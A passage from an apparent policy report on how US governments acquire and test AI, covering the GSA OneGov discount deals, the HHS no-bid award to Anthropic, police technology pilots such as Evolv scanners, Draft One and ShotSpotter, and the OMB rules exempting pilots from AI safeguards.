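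GAO dismissed the ChatGPT and Claude protests on 18 December 2025 without deciding whether any of this was true. GAO explained in *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) that GSA had not awarded a new contract. Carahsoft already had a contract to sell software from more than 300 companies to federal agencies, and GSA had added ChatGPT to it in June 2024. The $1 offer was a change to the price list. GAO treats such changes as contract administration, which it does not review.

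An exception applies when a change goes beyond the scope of the original contract, because the government should have opened the extra work to competition. Ask Sage tried to use this exception, but only an actual or prospective bidder for the contract can make that argument, and Ask Sage sold its products through Carahsoft, as OpenAI did. Ask Sage might lose sales because of the $1 price, but GAO does not count a supplier's losses as the direct economic interest that a protester needs. GAO applied the same reasoning in its decision on Claude.

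The White House Offer also reached agencies as a discount on their existing contracts. If a vendor is already on a government price list, GSA can cut its price to almost nothing without a new competition, and rivals that lose business may have no way to get GAO to examine the deal. Any real comparison then depends on the agency placing the order.

### What happened when the low prices ended

The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offers were all due to end on 30 September 2026, according to GSA's page for buyers. FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026) reports that Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, warned in August that prices would "eventually increase". By late November the three vendors had taken two different approaches.

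| Product | Original price | Original end date | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | September 2026 | 50% off usage charges until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency or per user | September 2026 | 40% off usage charges until January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | September 2026 | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Unchanged |

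OpenAI's new agreement, which GSA announced in September, runs for 27 months from 1 October 2026. Agencies pay half the usual rate for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, with no platform fee or minimum purchase. State, local and tribal governments can use the discount too. The agreement includes GSA's own contract terms for AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog summary of GSA's documents, OpenAI must also give GSA data on usage and savings, and the agreement includes a progress checkpoint after a year.

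Anthropic first extended its $1 offer by a month, to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). On 27 October GSA announced a 40 per cent discount on Claude, again with usage charges and no minimum. Anthropic estimates that the new discounts will save the government $1 billion.

GSA has given two different end dates for Gemini's original price. It announced an offer "valid through 2026" (GSA, 2025), but later gave buyers a date three months earlier. Google then extended the offer to 15 November. Two days after that date, GSA's website showed another extension, to 28 February 2027, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). Agencies have benefited from each extension, but they can't easily plan a budget or a competition around a price that might rise by thousands of dollars at a few weeks' notice or might not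 rise at all.

Usage charges let an agency shift spending from one model to another without breaking a contract, and a department that rarely uses the tool pays very little. But the bill is harder to predict. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites a warning from the analyst firm Gartner that vendors are not transparent about how they count and bill tokens. Forrester, another analyst firm, points out that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

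An agency's total bill can also rise sharply despite a discount if its use grows. Anthropic reports that use of Claude across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. An agency whose use grew that much would pay 12 times what its original use would have cost at full price, even after the 40 per cent discount. That may be worth the money if the tool saves enough work, but the agency will find out only if it measures the work saved as well as the tokens used.

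### The health department's no-bid award

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made Claude available to its workforce in December 2025, after the $1 offer. On 19 October 2026, 12 days before the offer was due to expire, HHS gave notice that it would award Anthropic a contract without competition. Alder (2026), in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, reports that the department wanted chat, drafting, summaries, data analysis and administrative controls, and argued that only Claude could meet its needs.

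Several companies sell products that do those things. The department's reasoning worked because it described what it needed as "continuity of the existing Claude deployment", and no other company can continue a Claude deployment. Tillipman read the notice as an admission that HHS depended on the product. She said avoiding the trouble of a switch was "not a normal justification" for skipping competition.

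HHS had a practical reason to act, because without a contract its employees could have lost the tool overnight, along with any work they had saved in it. Bruce (2026), in *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*, also describes the award's purpose as keeping Claude running. The department called the award limited and said it planned a competition that could give contracts to several AI companies. But HHS had known since the rollout that the $1 price was temporary, and it could have used those ten months to run the competition first.

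The Food and Drug Administration, part of the same department, had already begun moving Elsa, its staff chatbot, from Claude to Gemini. It did so after the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products during a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. This is evidence that an agency can change models when it has to, at least when employees use the agency's own chatbot and only the model behind it changes. It does not show what the move cost or how it affected the quality of the answers.

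### Loss leader or cheap trial?

Tillipman compares the OneGov prices to loss leaders, goods that a shop sells below cost to attract customers who will spend more later. In her view, the token price makes a deal look exciting and low-risk, while "the true economics" appear afterwards as running costs, dependence and a weaker bargaining position. She wants agencies to settle future prices and exit terms while they can still walk away.

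She also points to a federal rule on what the FAR calls "buying-in", which is offering a price below expected costs and planning to recover the loss later through contract changes or overpriced follow-on contracts. The rule does not ban low prices, but it tells contracting officers to guard against that recovery, for instance by getting the company to commit to prices for later years. A dollar for a whole agency is almost certainly below cost, but whether it counts as buying-in also depends on what vendors expected to charge afterwards. The later discounts of 40 and 50 per cent make it harder to argue that the new prices are inflated, although they are discounts from the vendors' own list prices, which can change.

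GSA sees the same deals as a way to learn. Laura Stanton, acting commissioner of its Federal Acquisition Service, said agencies had wanted to "try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition". Geoffrey Sage, an official in NASA's procurement office, said the deals had been "tremendous" for proving the tools' value. Anil Chaudhry, an AI adviser at the Transportation Department, defended taking "an educated risk that we can walk back". Smeltzer said some agencies had used the OneGov offers to negotiate their own contracts elsewhere, which suggests the low prices sometimes strengthened a buyer's position.

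An agency can also try a tool on a much smaller scale. Utah's state government, for example, gave Anthropic's programming tool to 34 developers for four weeks. Anthropic reports that 71 per cent of them estimated they had saved at least 20 hours by the end, but there was no comparison group. A pilot of that size is easy to stop if the results disappoint, whereas the OneGov prices encouraged federal departments to give their whole workforce access, which is much harder to withdraw.

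GSA was considering how to make the deals last while the first ones were still running. In 2025, its officials discussed how to keep costs from rising after the discounts ended, partly by making some deals longer than a year. In 2026, its deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, said the agency was working to turn short-term deals into "longer term, scalable programs", according to MeriTalk. This was prudent budgeting, but it also meant that GSA expected many of the trials to continue.

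Chaudhry and Tillipman disagree, in effect, about whether agencies can stop using a product once they have adopted it. A high renewal rate would not settle this, for the same reason that the Pentagon's renewals did not settle the argument over Microsoft. Better evidence would come from agencies where a cheaper rival product did at least as well in a documented test. If most of them switched, GSA would have good grounds to call the deals trials. If most stayed and cited the trouble of moving, Tillipman's diagnosis would look right.

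GSA knows who placed the 120 orders, so it could publish some of this, including how many agencies renewed, left or added a second vendor, what each paid per user before and after, and whether anyone compared products before renewing. Usage data from OpenAI won't be enough, because employees use a tool heavily when it is excellent but also when they no longer know how to work without it. HHS's promised competition could be an early test if the department scores the bidders on its own tasks and counts the cost of leaving Claude separately from product quality.

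## What an accuracy and safety assessment requires, and who carries it out

An assessment is documented testing of a system's accuracy, safety and effects on people, done before the system influences decisions. Agencies can assess a free product as well as a paid one, and some police departments have used trials to do so, with very uneven results.

### What the test has to settle

The hypothetical housing office that uses AI to rank applicants for emergency rent aid first has to define a good ranking. It may want the households most likely to lose their homes at the top, but the vendor may have trained the system to predict something easier to measure, such as which applicants caseworkers approved in the past. Zick and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that measures how ill people are by their past use of healthcare. It could predict healthcare use accurately for every racial group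 and still give too little help to people who had struggled to get care before.

The office also needs to compare the system with current practice. A system that misjudges 10 per cent of applications is better than caseworkers who misjudge 20 per cent, but worse than caseworkers who misjudge 5 per cent. An office that has never measured its own error rate will have to do so, preferably on the same applications used to test the system.

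Some errors do more harm than others. If the system ranks a desperate family too low, the family may lose its home, while ranking a secure family too high delays payment to someone else. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, and it can also hide discrimination. Zick and colleagues describe a tool for predicting reoffending that is wrong equally often about Black and white people, but its errors label Black people as high-risk and white people as low-risk. The vendor could truthfully report equal accuracy for both groups.

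Staff should take part in the test, because their reactions affect the outcome. The two government checklists that Zick and colleagues studied depend on a person to make high-risk decisions, but people tend to rely too much on a computer's recommendation. Local conditions also affect the outcome, and they change. For example, if doctors start screening younger patients for cancer, software trained on older patients' scans will receive images unlike its training data.

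Before the test begins, the office should write down a result that would make it reject the system. For example, it might reject a system that puts more than 2 per cent of the most urgent families in the bottom half of the list.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a caseworker checks 30 rankings and finds no mistakes. A system that is wrong 10 per cent of the time would have only about a 4 per cent chance of getting all 30 right (0.9 to the power of 30), so an error rate above 10 per cent is unlikely. But a system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would pass the same test about one time in five.

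If a system makes no errors in *n* cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 cases without an error, the true rate could still be up to about 10 per cent, and after 300, up to about 1 per cent. The rule comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of *n* correct results when the error rate is *p*, equal to 5 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for small error rates *p* is about 3/*n*.

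The housing office would therefore need to test the system on about 150 urgent families, and find no errors, to be confident of meeting its 2 per cent limit. If it found even one error, it would need more cases. To keep the test from affecting anyone's aid, the office could run the system on old applications whose outcomes it knows, or on new ones without showing staff the rankings.

The same arithmetic applies to each group of people separately. If 30 of 300 test cases involve applicants who speak little English, a system that gets all 30 right could still be wrong for up to 10 per cent of such applicants.

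The rule also holds only if the test cases resemble real ones and somebody would notice each error. An officer who tried Clearview on a selfie was not testing it on a realistic case, and an officer who mistook a lookalike for the suspect missed an error.

### Why most alarms can be false

Systems that look for something rare can produce mostly false alarms even when they are fairly accurate. For example, a scanner might detect 90 per cent of guns and give a false alarm for 4 per cent of people without a gun. The table shows the results expected if it checked 100,000 people.

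| People carrying a gun | Armed people scanned | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 3,600 | 71% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 3,960 | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 3,996 | 2.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

The scanner works equally well in every row. When one person in 1,000 has a gun, officers stop about 44 unarmed people for each armed one, because the scanner checks far more unarmed people and wrongly flags some of them. A licence plate reader that looks for a few stolen cars among thousands of vehicles has the same problem. To estimate how many of its alerts will be right, a police department therefore needs to know how common the target is on its own streets as well as the vendor's accuracy percentage.

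### New York's subway scanners

In the summer of 2024, New York's police tried scanners of this kind at 20 subway stations over 30 days, using AI-powered weapon detectors from Evolv, a Massachusetts company. Mayor Eric Adams predicted that every turnstile would eventually be able to detect a gun, CBS News reports. In late August, after the trial ended but before police had published any results, he called it "very impressive", according to ArcaMax.

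The police released the results about two months after the trial, following several requests from the news outlet City & State (2024). In 2,749 scans, officers found 12 knives and no guns, and the scanners gave 118 false alarms.

The trial provided enough data to estimate the false alarm rate, which was 4.3 per cent. For similar riders, the true rate probably lies between 3.5 and 5.1 per cent. At the trial's rate, a station that scanned 10,000 people a day would wrongly flag about 430 of them. If every knife in the trial set off an alarm, about one alarm in 11 was for a real weapon.

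The trial showed almost nothing about how well the scanners detect guns. Without searching people the scanners had cleared, police could not know whether none of the riders had a gun or a scanner had missed one. They could have tested detection directly by sending plain-clothes officers through with unloaded guns in their bags and under their coats.

New York police reported the results from their subway weapons scanners in a four-sentence statement. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, the statement did not include how long each scan took, how many officers the scanners needed or how many riders refused to be scanned. Without those figures, nobody outside the department could compare the scanners with other ways of using the same officers.

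The police ran the trial, judged it and chose what to publish. In October they said they were still evaluating it and had not signed a contract with Evolv. The Legal Aid Society, which had opposed the scanners from the start, called the pilot "objectively a failure". The pilot gave the city no evidence for buying gun detectors, but it was too poorly designed to show that they don't work. The city's Department of Investigation was looking into the pilot.

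### AI-written police reports

Axon, which supplies Denver's plate readers, also sells Draft One, AI software that turns audio from an officer's body camera into a draft police report. The officer then checks and edits the draft. EFF notes that Axon claims the software halves the time officers spend writing reports.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tested that claim during a free 90-day trial that ended in late November 2024. Deputy Chief Gina Burington told a city Assembly committee that the department had hoped the software would save significant time, but it had not (Early, 2024, *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports*). Reviewing the drafts took up much of the time officers gained. The software also missed anything that an officer had seen but not said aloud.

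The department decided not to adopt Draft One because the trial did not deliver the particular benefit it wanted, although it was open to trying again as the technology improved. The pilot served its purpose by informing that decision. But the police judged the trial themselves, and Early reports neither how many officers took part nor how many minutes they saved, so another city cannot easily tell how reliable the finding is.

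*No Man's Hand* (2024) describes a much stronger test, a randomised controlled trial with 85 patrol officers and 755 reports in Manchester, New Hampshire. Randomisation matters because officers who volunteer to try new software may already write faster than their colleagues. The researchers also registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards. AI assistance made no significant difference to how long officers took to write reports. A second analysis, of 6,084 reports over a full year, had the same result.

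But the officers felt strongly that Draft One had made them more efficient. Matthew Barter of the Manchester police, who worked on the study, told Proof News that having less to think about "feels like time savings" (*Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*). He thought officers had probably spent the time correcting drafts and entering data that the software couldn't handle.

Departments have reason to be careful with evidence from satisfied users. Axon (2025) reports that its report-writing software, Draft One, had saved officers 2.2 million minutes on more than 100,000 reports, or up to 22 minutes each, and that users complete a survey about whether it saved them time. A sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, told Police Magazine that his department's writing time had fallen by 82 per cent, while Axon quotes 67 per cent for the same department. Actual savings may differ between departments, since a long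 narrative leaves more time to save than a short one. But without a randomised comparison, a department can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of which officers and incidents it chose.

Fort Collins found that Draft One worked badly in its downtown bar district because of the noise, Fortune (2024) reports. A demonstration would probably have missed this. Departments also differed in how much harm they would risk. Oklahoma City's police used Draft One only for minor incidents without arrests, while officers in Lafayette, Indiana, could use it for any case.

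If a prosecutor may rely on the report, measuring its quality matters more than measuring how long it took to write. In Axon's own double-blind study of quality, *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024), the drafts scored better than officers' own narratives for terminology and coherence, and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. The company also "could not detect" a statistically significant difference between races in mistakes, omissions or incriminating words.

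A finding of no difference between groups is more reassuring when the study covers more reports. If the software made mistakes in 5 per cent of reports about one group and 10 per cent about another, a study with 100 reports about each group would miss the difference about three times in four. An 80 per cent chance of finding it would require more than 400 reports about each group.

More cities are considering these products. In July 2025 the Berkeley Criminal Law & Justice Center (2025) advised that if the city's police proposed Draft One or a similar product, Berkeley's council should either wait for more research or have a research institution design a pilot with a staged rollout. In July 2026 San Diego's police asked vendors for information about AI report-writing programs, according to McWhinney (2026) in *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*. San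 Diego could copy the Manchester trial's design but would need new results, because the Anchorage and Manchester trials tested 2024 software and newer products may leave officers with fewer mistakes to correct.

### ShotSpotter in Durham

Durham, North Carolina, arranged an outside evaluation of its 12-month ShotSpotter pilot, which began in December 2022. The city paid the company $197,500, although three months were free under the contract. It paid another $27,925 to connect the alerts to its dispatch system. Duke University's Wilson Center for Science and Justice did the evaluation for free, according to Axios' *How ShotSpotter did in Durham during its one-year pilot* (2024).

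Cook and Soliman (2024), in *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, compared the three square miles with sensors to the rest of the city, before and during the pilot. They needed the comparison because police had raised the priority of all gunshot reports citywide on the day the sensors went live. The median response time fell by 130 seconds in the pilot area and by 56 seconds elsewhere, so Cook and Soliman credited ShotSpotter with the 74-second difference. If they had looked only at the pilot area, they would have overestimated the benefit by about three-quarters.

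They also compared the sensors with what the police already had, which was residents calling 911, the US emergency number.

| How police learned of possible gunfire | Reports | Shootings that officers confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter alert only | 825 | 73 | 9% |
| 911 call only | 408 | 113 | 28% |
| Both | 214 | 96 | 45% |
| Total | 1,447 | 282 | 19% |

The sensors more than doubled the number of reports. They alerted police to 73 confirmed shootings that nobody had called about, and officers made seven arrests in those cases, six of them directly connected to the shooting. But of the 52 known incidents in which someone was wounded or killed, ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26, while residents called about 50. The system is not designed to detect shots inside buildings or cars, which explains some of the misses. Equipment faults and human error caused eight of them.

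Some of the 752 unconfirmed ShotSpotter-only alerts may have been real gunfire, because officers can arrive after a real shot and find no witness or shell casing. Cook and Soliman therefore could not estimate the false alarm rate. They also could not tell whether the pilot had reduced gun violence, because the number of people shot varied so much from quarter to quarter that even a valuable 10 per cent reduction would have been undetectable.

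Faster arrival did not lead to more arrests, evidence or witnesses in cases where somebody had also called 911. It may have saved one man's life, and Cook and Soliman point out that saving a single life could justify the system's annual cost. They also found that police could have saved money by sending one car instead of two to alerts for only one or two shots, which made up 60 per cent of all alerts but 30 per cent of confirmed shootings.

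*ShotSpotter in Durham, NC*, a separate study by Kelly, Weis Gammell and Bass-Patel, examined effects on residents through interviews with 30 people who lived in the pilot area. According to a summary from the Wilson Center for Science and Justice (2024), two strongly supported continuing, eight strongly opposed it, and ten were unsure or had conditions. Some said they would support the system if data showed that it worked. Thirty people are too few to represent a neighbourhood, but they can raise concerns that police records don't contain.

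Cook and Soliman made no recommendation. The Duke Chronicle's *Duke study presented before ShotSpotter shutdown vote shows mixed results* (2024) reports that the council heard their findings and then voted, in effect, to end the programme. Council members could disagree about whether 74 seconds and seven arrests were worth the money, but they had those figures to inform their decision.

### Fayetteville's missing records

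Fayetteville, in the same state, asked for an evaluation much later. Its ShotSpotter sensors went live in September 2023. A year later the council renewed the contract for $210,000 and requested an independent study, according to CityView's *Duke study casts doubt on effectiveness of ShotSpotter in Fayetteville*. The city commissioned the Wilson Center to do the study, and the center published its results in August 2025, as the next renewal approached.

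*Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025) covers the system's first 18 months. The researchers found that the sensors brought in more reports and that police reached the scene faster. They could not measure the accuracy of the alerts or compare it with that of 911 calls. The police manual gave officers exact instructions for recording what they found after a ShotSpotter alert but had no specific procedure for 911 calls about gunfire, so the researchers had much less information about those calls.

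The city could have avoided much of this problem by having officers fill in a short form after each 911 call, starting in 2023. By the time the council asked for a study, nobody could collect the missing information.

SoundThinking, which owns ShotSpotter, took a more favourable view in its *Evaluation of Duke Law Study on Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, saying the study "confirms what the technology is designed to do", namely deliver faster and more precise responses. The study supports the claim about speed, but Gettleman and Kendall could not tell whether faster responses had helped victims or investigations. They too made no recommendation.

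### Who should do the testing

Vendors know their products best and can test them on far more data than a city has, but they gain from good results and can choose what to measure. Some city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed still thought vendors should be responsible for monitoring performance, often because they doubted their own staff had the time or skill.

Hana, an IT analyst, and her colleagues developed their own measures of whether their city's gunshot detection system was still effective, because the vendor provided neither results nor advice on how to get them. Hugo, a chief information officer, preferred to have the city choose the criteria because a vendor might report selectively. Johnson and colleagues agree that government employees are usually better placed than vendors to decide what matters to residents.

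An agency can know what matters in an AI system without knowing how to measure it. Jennifer, the privacy manager, said she would ask vendors for a statistic and then wonder, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" Vendors also tested products on their own private data, so cities could not compare one company's score with another's. Several employees wanted an independent body to certify products. That would help small cities, but a certificate could not show how a product performs in a specific local setting, such as Draft One outside a particular row of bars.

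Zick and colleagues argue that a checklist helps an expert remember what to examine but does not give a purchasing officer that expertise. They asked a Harvard research group to find ways to comply with a well-known AI procurement checklist while defeating its purpose. The group imagined a vendor of software that decides who gets a vaccine first. The vendor could supply the age, sex and race of the patients in its training data, as the checklist required, but leave out how many had weak immune systems, which a purchasing officer might not think to ask about.

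Durham sensibly had the police supply and explain the records, outside researchers analyse them, and elected officials decide. Few cities can count on a free study from a nearby university, but many could ask a city auditor, a neighbouring government or a local college to check a sample of results. Publication is a further safeguard, since Zick and colleagues warn that even a very good expert will miss some errors. New Yorkers had only four sentences to read, but Durham's readers could check how Cook and Soliman had reached the figure of 74 seconds.

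### Would an ordinary purchase have done better?

Normal procurement review may not have caught the faults of free products, although people who worry about these products assume it would. In *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, Crump (2016) gives reasons for doubt, drawing on a study of surveillance systems that public bodies in Seattle, Oakland and San Diego acquired with federal grants.

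Seattle's council authorised the police to accept a grant of about $3.6 million for counter-terrorism training. The police spent roughly $82,500 of it on a drone, which the authorisation had not mentioned. "We didn't even know we owned drones," said Nick Licata, one of the council members who had approved the money. Members learned of the purchase from the media in 2012.

That year the council also voted unanimously for a wireless network with 30 cameras, which police said was for watching the port and shoreline. Some of the cameras turned out to cover residential areas, and the network could track people's wi-fi devices. After public protests, the mayor ended the drone programme and the city never activated the network.

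In Oakland, by contrast, city staff told the council early on about their plan for a centre that would combine data from cameras and other sensors. In July 2010 a council committee approved $2.9 million for it in less than two minutes, without asking a question. The full council then passed it as one of 65 items in a single vote. Nobody on the council had understood what the plan meant. Residents did not object in large numbers until 2013, when staff returned for more money. The council eventually limited the centre to the port and had a citizens' group write a privacy policy.

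San Diego's regional police data agency did the most technical checking. Before it introduced facial recognition, staff sent vendors questionnaires, visited them and watched demonstrations. No officer with a free Clearview account did as much, but a demonstration doesn't measure how often photographs taken on local streets produce wrong matches. The elected officials who oversaw the agency were only "dimly aware" of the system until journalists and campaigners revealed it in 2013, when officers already had 178 tablets that could run it.

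Crump chose these cities because reporters or campaigners had already exposed a problem and there were enough records to study, so the cases show that official approval can be a formality, but not how often it is. Crump also mentions a review in Seattle that worked. In 2008 the council allowed cameras in three more parks for 21 months to see whether they reduced crime. The city auditor, who was outside the police department, found no evidence that they had. The council ordered the cameras removed, even though the city had spent about $406,000 installing them.

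Johnson and colleagues' more recent interviews suggest that reviewers still seldom ask whether a product works. In many of the seven cities, an IT review was the only check that applied to AI. Staff looked at security, compatibility, ease of use and set-up, but did not usually ask whether the system did its job, measured the right thing or had been trained on data that resembled local data. Reviewers tend to assume that ordinary software has been programmed correctly.

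Vendors seldom volunteered the missing information. Employees in several cities asked for accuracy figures broken down by demographic group, and vendors refused. Some companies would not answer basic questions because they considered the information their intellectual property. Some vendors did disclose problems. For example, a drone company disclosed where its autonomous flight worked poorly, so the city could keep the drones out of those places.

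A full purchase would therefore not have guaranteed the housing office an accurate ranking. Anchorage learned more from a free trial than many cities learn from competitive bidding, because it used the product and asked whether it had delivered the promised benefit. A weak review may include hardly any accuracy testing, so an agency that skips the review may lose little of that testing.

The most basic thing an agency loses when it gets a system for free is visibility, because a purchase leaves a record that a colleague, a councillor or a reporter can find. That record may be too vague to help, as Seattle's drone shows, but officers' free Clearview accounts often left their employers with no record at all.

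The agency also loses the chance to negotiate terms. Some cities now add clauses from the GovAI Coalition's template that require the vendor to fix AI failures and let the city monitor and audit performance. An employee who clicks "accept" on a free account gets none of these protections. A city that signs a no-cost pilot agreement could still ask for the clauses, and it has some bargaining power while the vendor is hoping for a sale.

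Finally, a review gives someone the chance to refuse a product. Rebecca, a chief data and analytics officer in one of the seven cities, asked a vendor for basic information about its model's performance, and the vendor said it was "proprietary". Her city required an AI review before any purchase, so she turned the product down. In other cities, reviewers couldn't reject products, and purchases went ahead even when vendors had failed to meet the city's standards.

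## How current rules treat pilots and free products

Whether a free product gets an official check depends mainly on what triggers the rule. Rules triggered by spending, such as a city's cost threshold, don't cover free products. Rules triggered by a contract or a solicitation may cover a one-dollar deal but usually don't cover a gift or a free account. Rules triggered by use apply once officials start using a system, whatever it cost, although some exempt pilots.

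The US federal government has rules for both AI contracts and AI use. On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) governs how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) governs how they acquire it. Neither memorandum applies to city governments, so they did not cover the police pilots in Denver and Los Angeles.

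### What M-25-21 requires

M-25-21 covers AI that is "developed, used, or acquired" by or for an agency. Because of the word "used", an agency that receives a system as a gift has the same duties as one that buys it. The memorandum does not cover national security systems or most research, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its main safeguards.

Those safeguards apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, detecting weapons, tracking private vehicles over time in public and deciding who gets public housing. A federal police force that wanted to try Evolv's scanners or Clearview would have to treat the use as high-impact or explain in writing why it was not.

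Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions. It must also write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with the existing process and covers data quality, cost, and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. An employee who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. If the vendor keeps its model secret, the agency must still test it, for example by sending it queries and checking the answers.

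After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, let people appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this, and OMB requires them to stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. OMB sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of test cases, so an agency could rely on a test too small to find serious problems.

An agency can also avoid the safeguards by deciding that the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision. In *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, Alder (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management, the federal human resources agency, took this approach to hiring in August 2026, advising that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably does not need the extra safeguards. M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be high-impact, so the advice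 is compatible with it only if a person really makes the decision.

### The four conditions for a pilot

M-25-21 exempts a pilot from the safeguards if it meets four conditions. This exemption is new since the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, according to *Who Governs Government AI* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group.

OMB had a reasonable case for the exemption for pilots. An agency cannot find out everything about a system before using it, and requiring a full impact assessment for every small trial would discourage trials like Anchorage's, which showed that a product did not deliver what the police wanted. But the exemption also covers pilots in which the AI affects real decisions about people.

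The pilot must be "of limited scale and duration", but OMB does not set a maximum number of people or days. A month's trial by five caseworkers clearly qualifies, but an official might also call a year's use by an entire department limited because it has an end date. OMB does not limit extensions either. Extensions kept Denver's eight-month camera pilot going until 2026.

The agency's chief AI officer must certify that the pilot may go forward, and the agency must keep a central record of the certification. A senior official therefore has to know about the pilot, whereas officers could open Clearview accounts without telling their managers. But OMB does not specify what the chief AI officer should examine before certifying a pilot, such as earlier test results or a plan for counting errors. The chief AI officer is also responsible for promoting AI adoption. Langevin points out that some chief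 AI officers have technical expertise and dedicated staff, while others hold the post temporarily or alongside unrelated work.

When possible, "individuals who may interact with the AI" must be able to opt into and out of the pilot, with enough notice to make an informed choice. This requirement suits a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, because a user can ask for a human instead. It is harder to apply to someone whose photograph comes up in a face search, or whose claim is ranked low on a screen that only a caseworker sees. The system affects those people, but they arguably never interact with it, so an agency that read the words narrowly could offer the choice only to its own staff.

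Finally, the agency must apply the normal safeguards "where practicable". Under a strict reading, most of them would still apply, because an agency can usually test a system on old cases before using it on new ones. But an official who has accepted a free trial starting next week could argue that there is no time to test. OMB does not require the agency to record which safeguards it left out, or why.

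The exemption covers only the pilot. To keep a high-impact system afterwards, the agency must meet the memorandum's full requirements. This is stronger protection than residents of most cities have, but the assessment may still come too late to avoid lock-in.

### Why an official might prefer a pilot to a waiver

M-25-21 also lets a chief AI officer waive one or more of the safeguards if following them would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". OMB requires much more paperwork for a waiver than for a pilot.

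| | Waiver | Pilot exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards affected | One or more, for a specific system | All, except where practicable |
| Written risk assessment | Required | Not required |
| Yearly recertification | Required | Not required |
| Report to OMB on the decision | Within 30 days | Not required |
| Public summary with reasons | Required | Not required |

Pilots go through a lighter process, so an official who wants to use a product before anyone has tested it has an incentive to call the project a pilot. That process makes sense for a small, short trial, but OMB did not define how small or short a pilot must be.

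### What the public can find out about federal pilots

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list pilots in a yearly inventory of their AI uses and publish a version of it. An entry can include the system's purpose and vendor, the pilot's start date and whether the use is high-impact. Agencies may withhold details that the law protects, but they may not withhold information to avoid embarrassment. The Defense Department and intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory.

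The inventory form has no field for a pilot's end date, the number of people it affects or the chief AI officer's certification. OMB requires answers about testing, impact assessments, independent review and appeals only for high-impact systems that are fully deployed. A resident who finds a face recognition pilot in the inventory might therefore learn when it began but not whether anyone has tested it.

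AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of OMB's data file, counts 3,611 AI uses at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventory. About one in eight (440) were pilots. Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, and Government Executive (2026) reports that 215 of those were at Veterans Affairs. Agencies described another 110 as presumed high-impact but not actually high-impact.

Agencies reported that testing was complete for 45 of the 445 high-impact uses and in progress for 82. They gave no answer for the other 318. AI Analytics highlights the missing answers, but they are weak evidence of neglect because OMB did not require answers about systems still in a pilot or under development. The answers agencies did give are self-reported, and nobody audited them for the inventory.

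Chatbots for general office work are even less visible. OMB lets an agency report common uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarising long reports and writing code. An agency that gave every employee a one-dollar chatbot could report it once for each kind of task. It would have to list any high-impact use separately, but someone would first have to notice that a draft was going to affect a decision about a person's rights.

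M-25-21 requires agencies to publish waivers and any decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact, but it does not mention publishing pilot certifications. The public therefore cannot use the inventory to check which of the 440 pilots relied on the exemption or whether a chief AI officer certified them.

### Which free offers M-25-22 reaches

M-25-22 contains many of the terms an agency would want before a free trial. OMB tells agencies to test proposed products as far as practicable before choosing one. Independent evaluations must use the agency's own data, which the vendor should not be able to see. Contracts must let the agency monitor performance and bar the vendor from training its commercial products on non-public government data without consent. Contracts must also address lock-in, for example through clear prices and a way to move data to another supplier.

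However, the memorandum applies only to contracts that follow a solicitation issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to options to renew or extend older contracts after that date. An employee who opens a free account issues no solicitation, and an agency that accepts a gift or signs an agreement for gratuitous services normally doesn't issue one either. The agency could ask for the same terms in all three cases, but M-25-22 would not require it to.

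The OneGov deals are harder to classify. GSA announced the one-dollar prices before M-25-22's start date, as changes to an existing contract. If an agency later asked for quotes and placed its own order, that request might count as a solicitation, depending on how the agency's lawyers read the memorandum. M-25-22 would clearly apply if the agency later used an option to extend the contract. Its protections against lock-in could therefore begin to apply only after a year of use at the token price.

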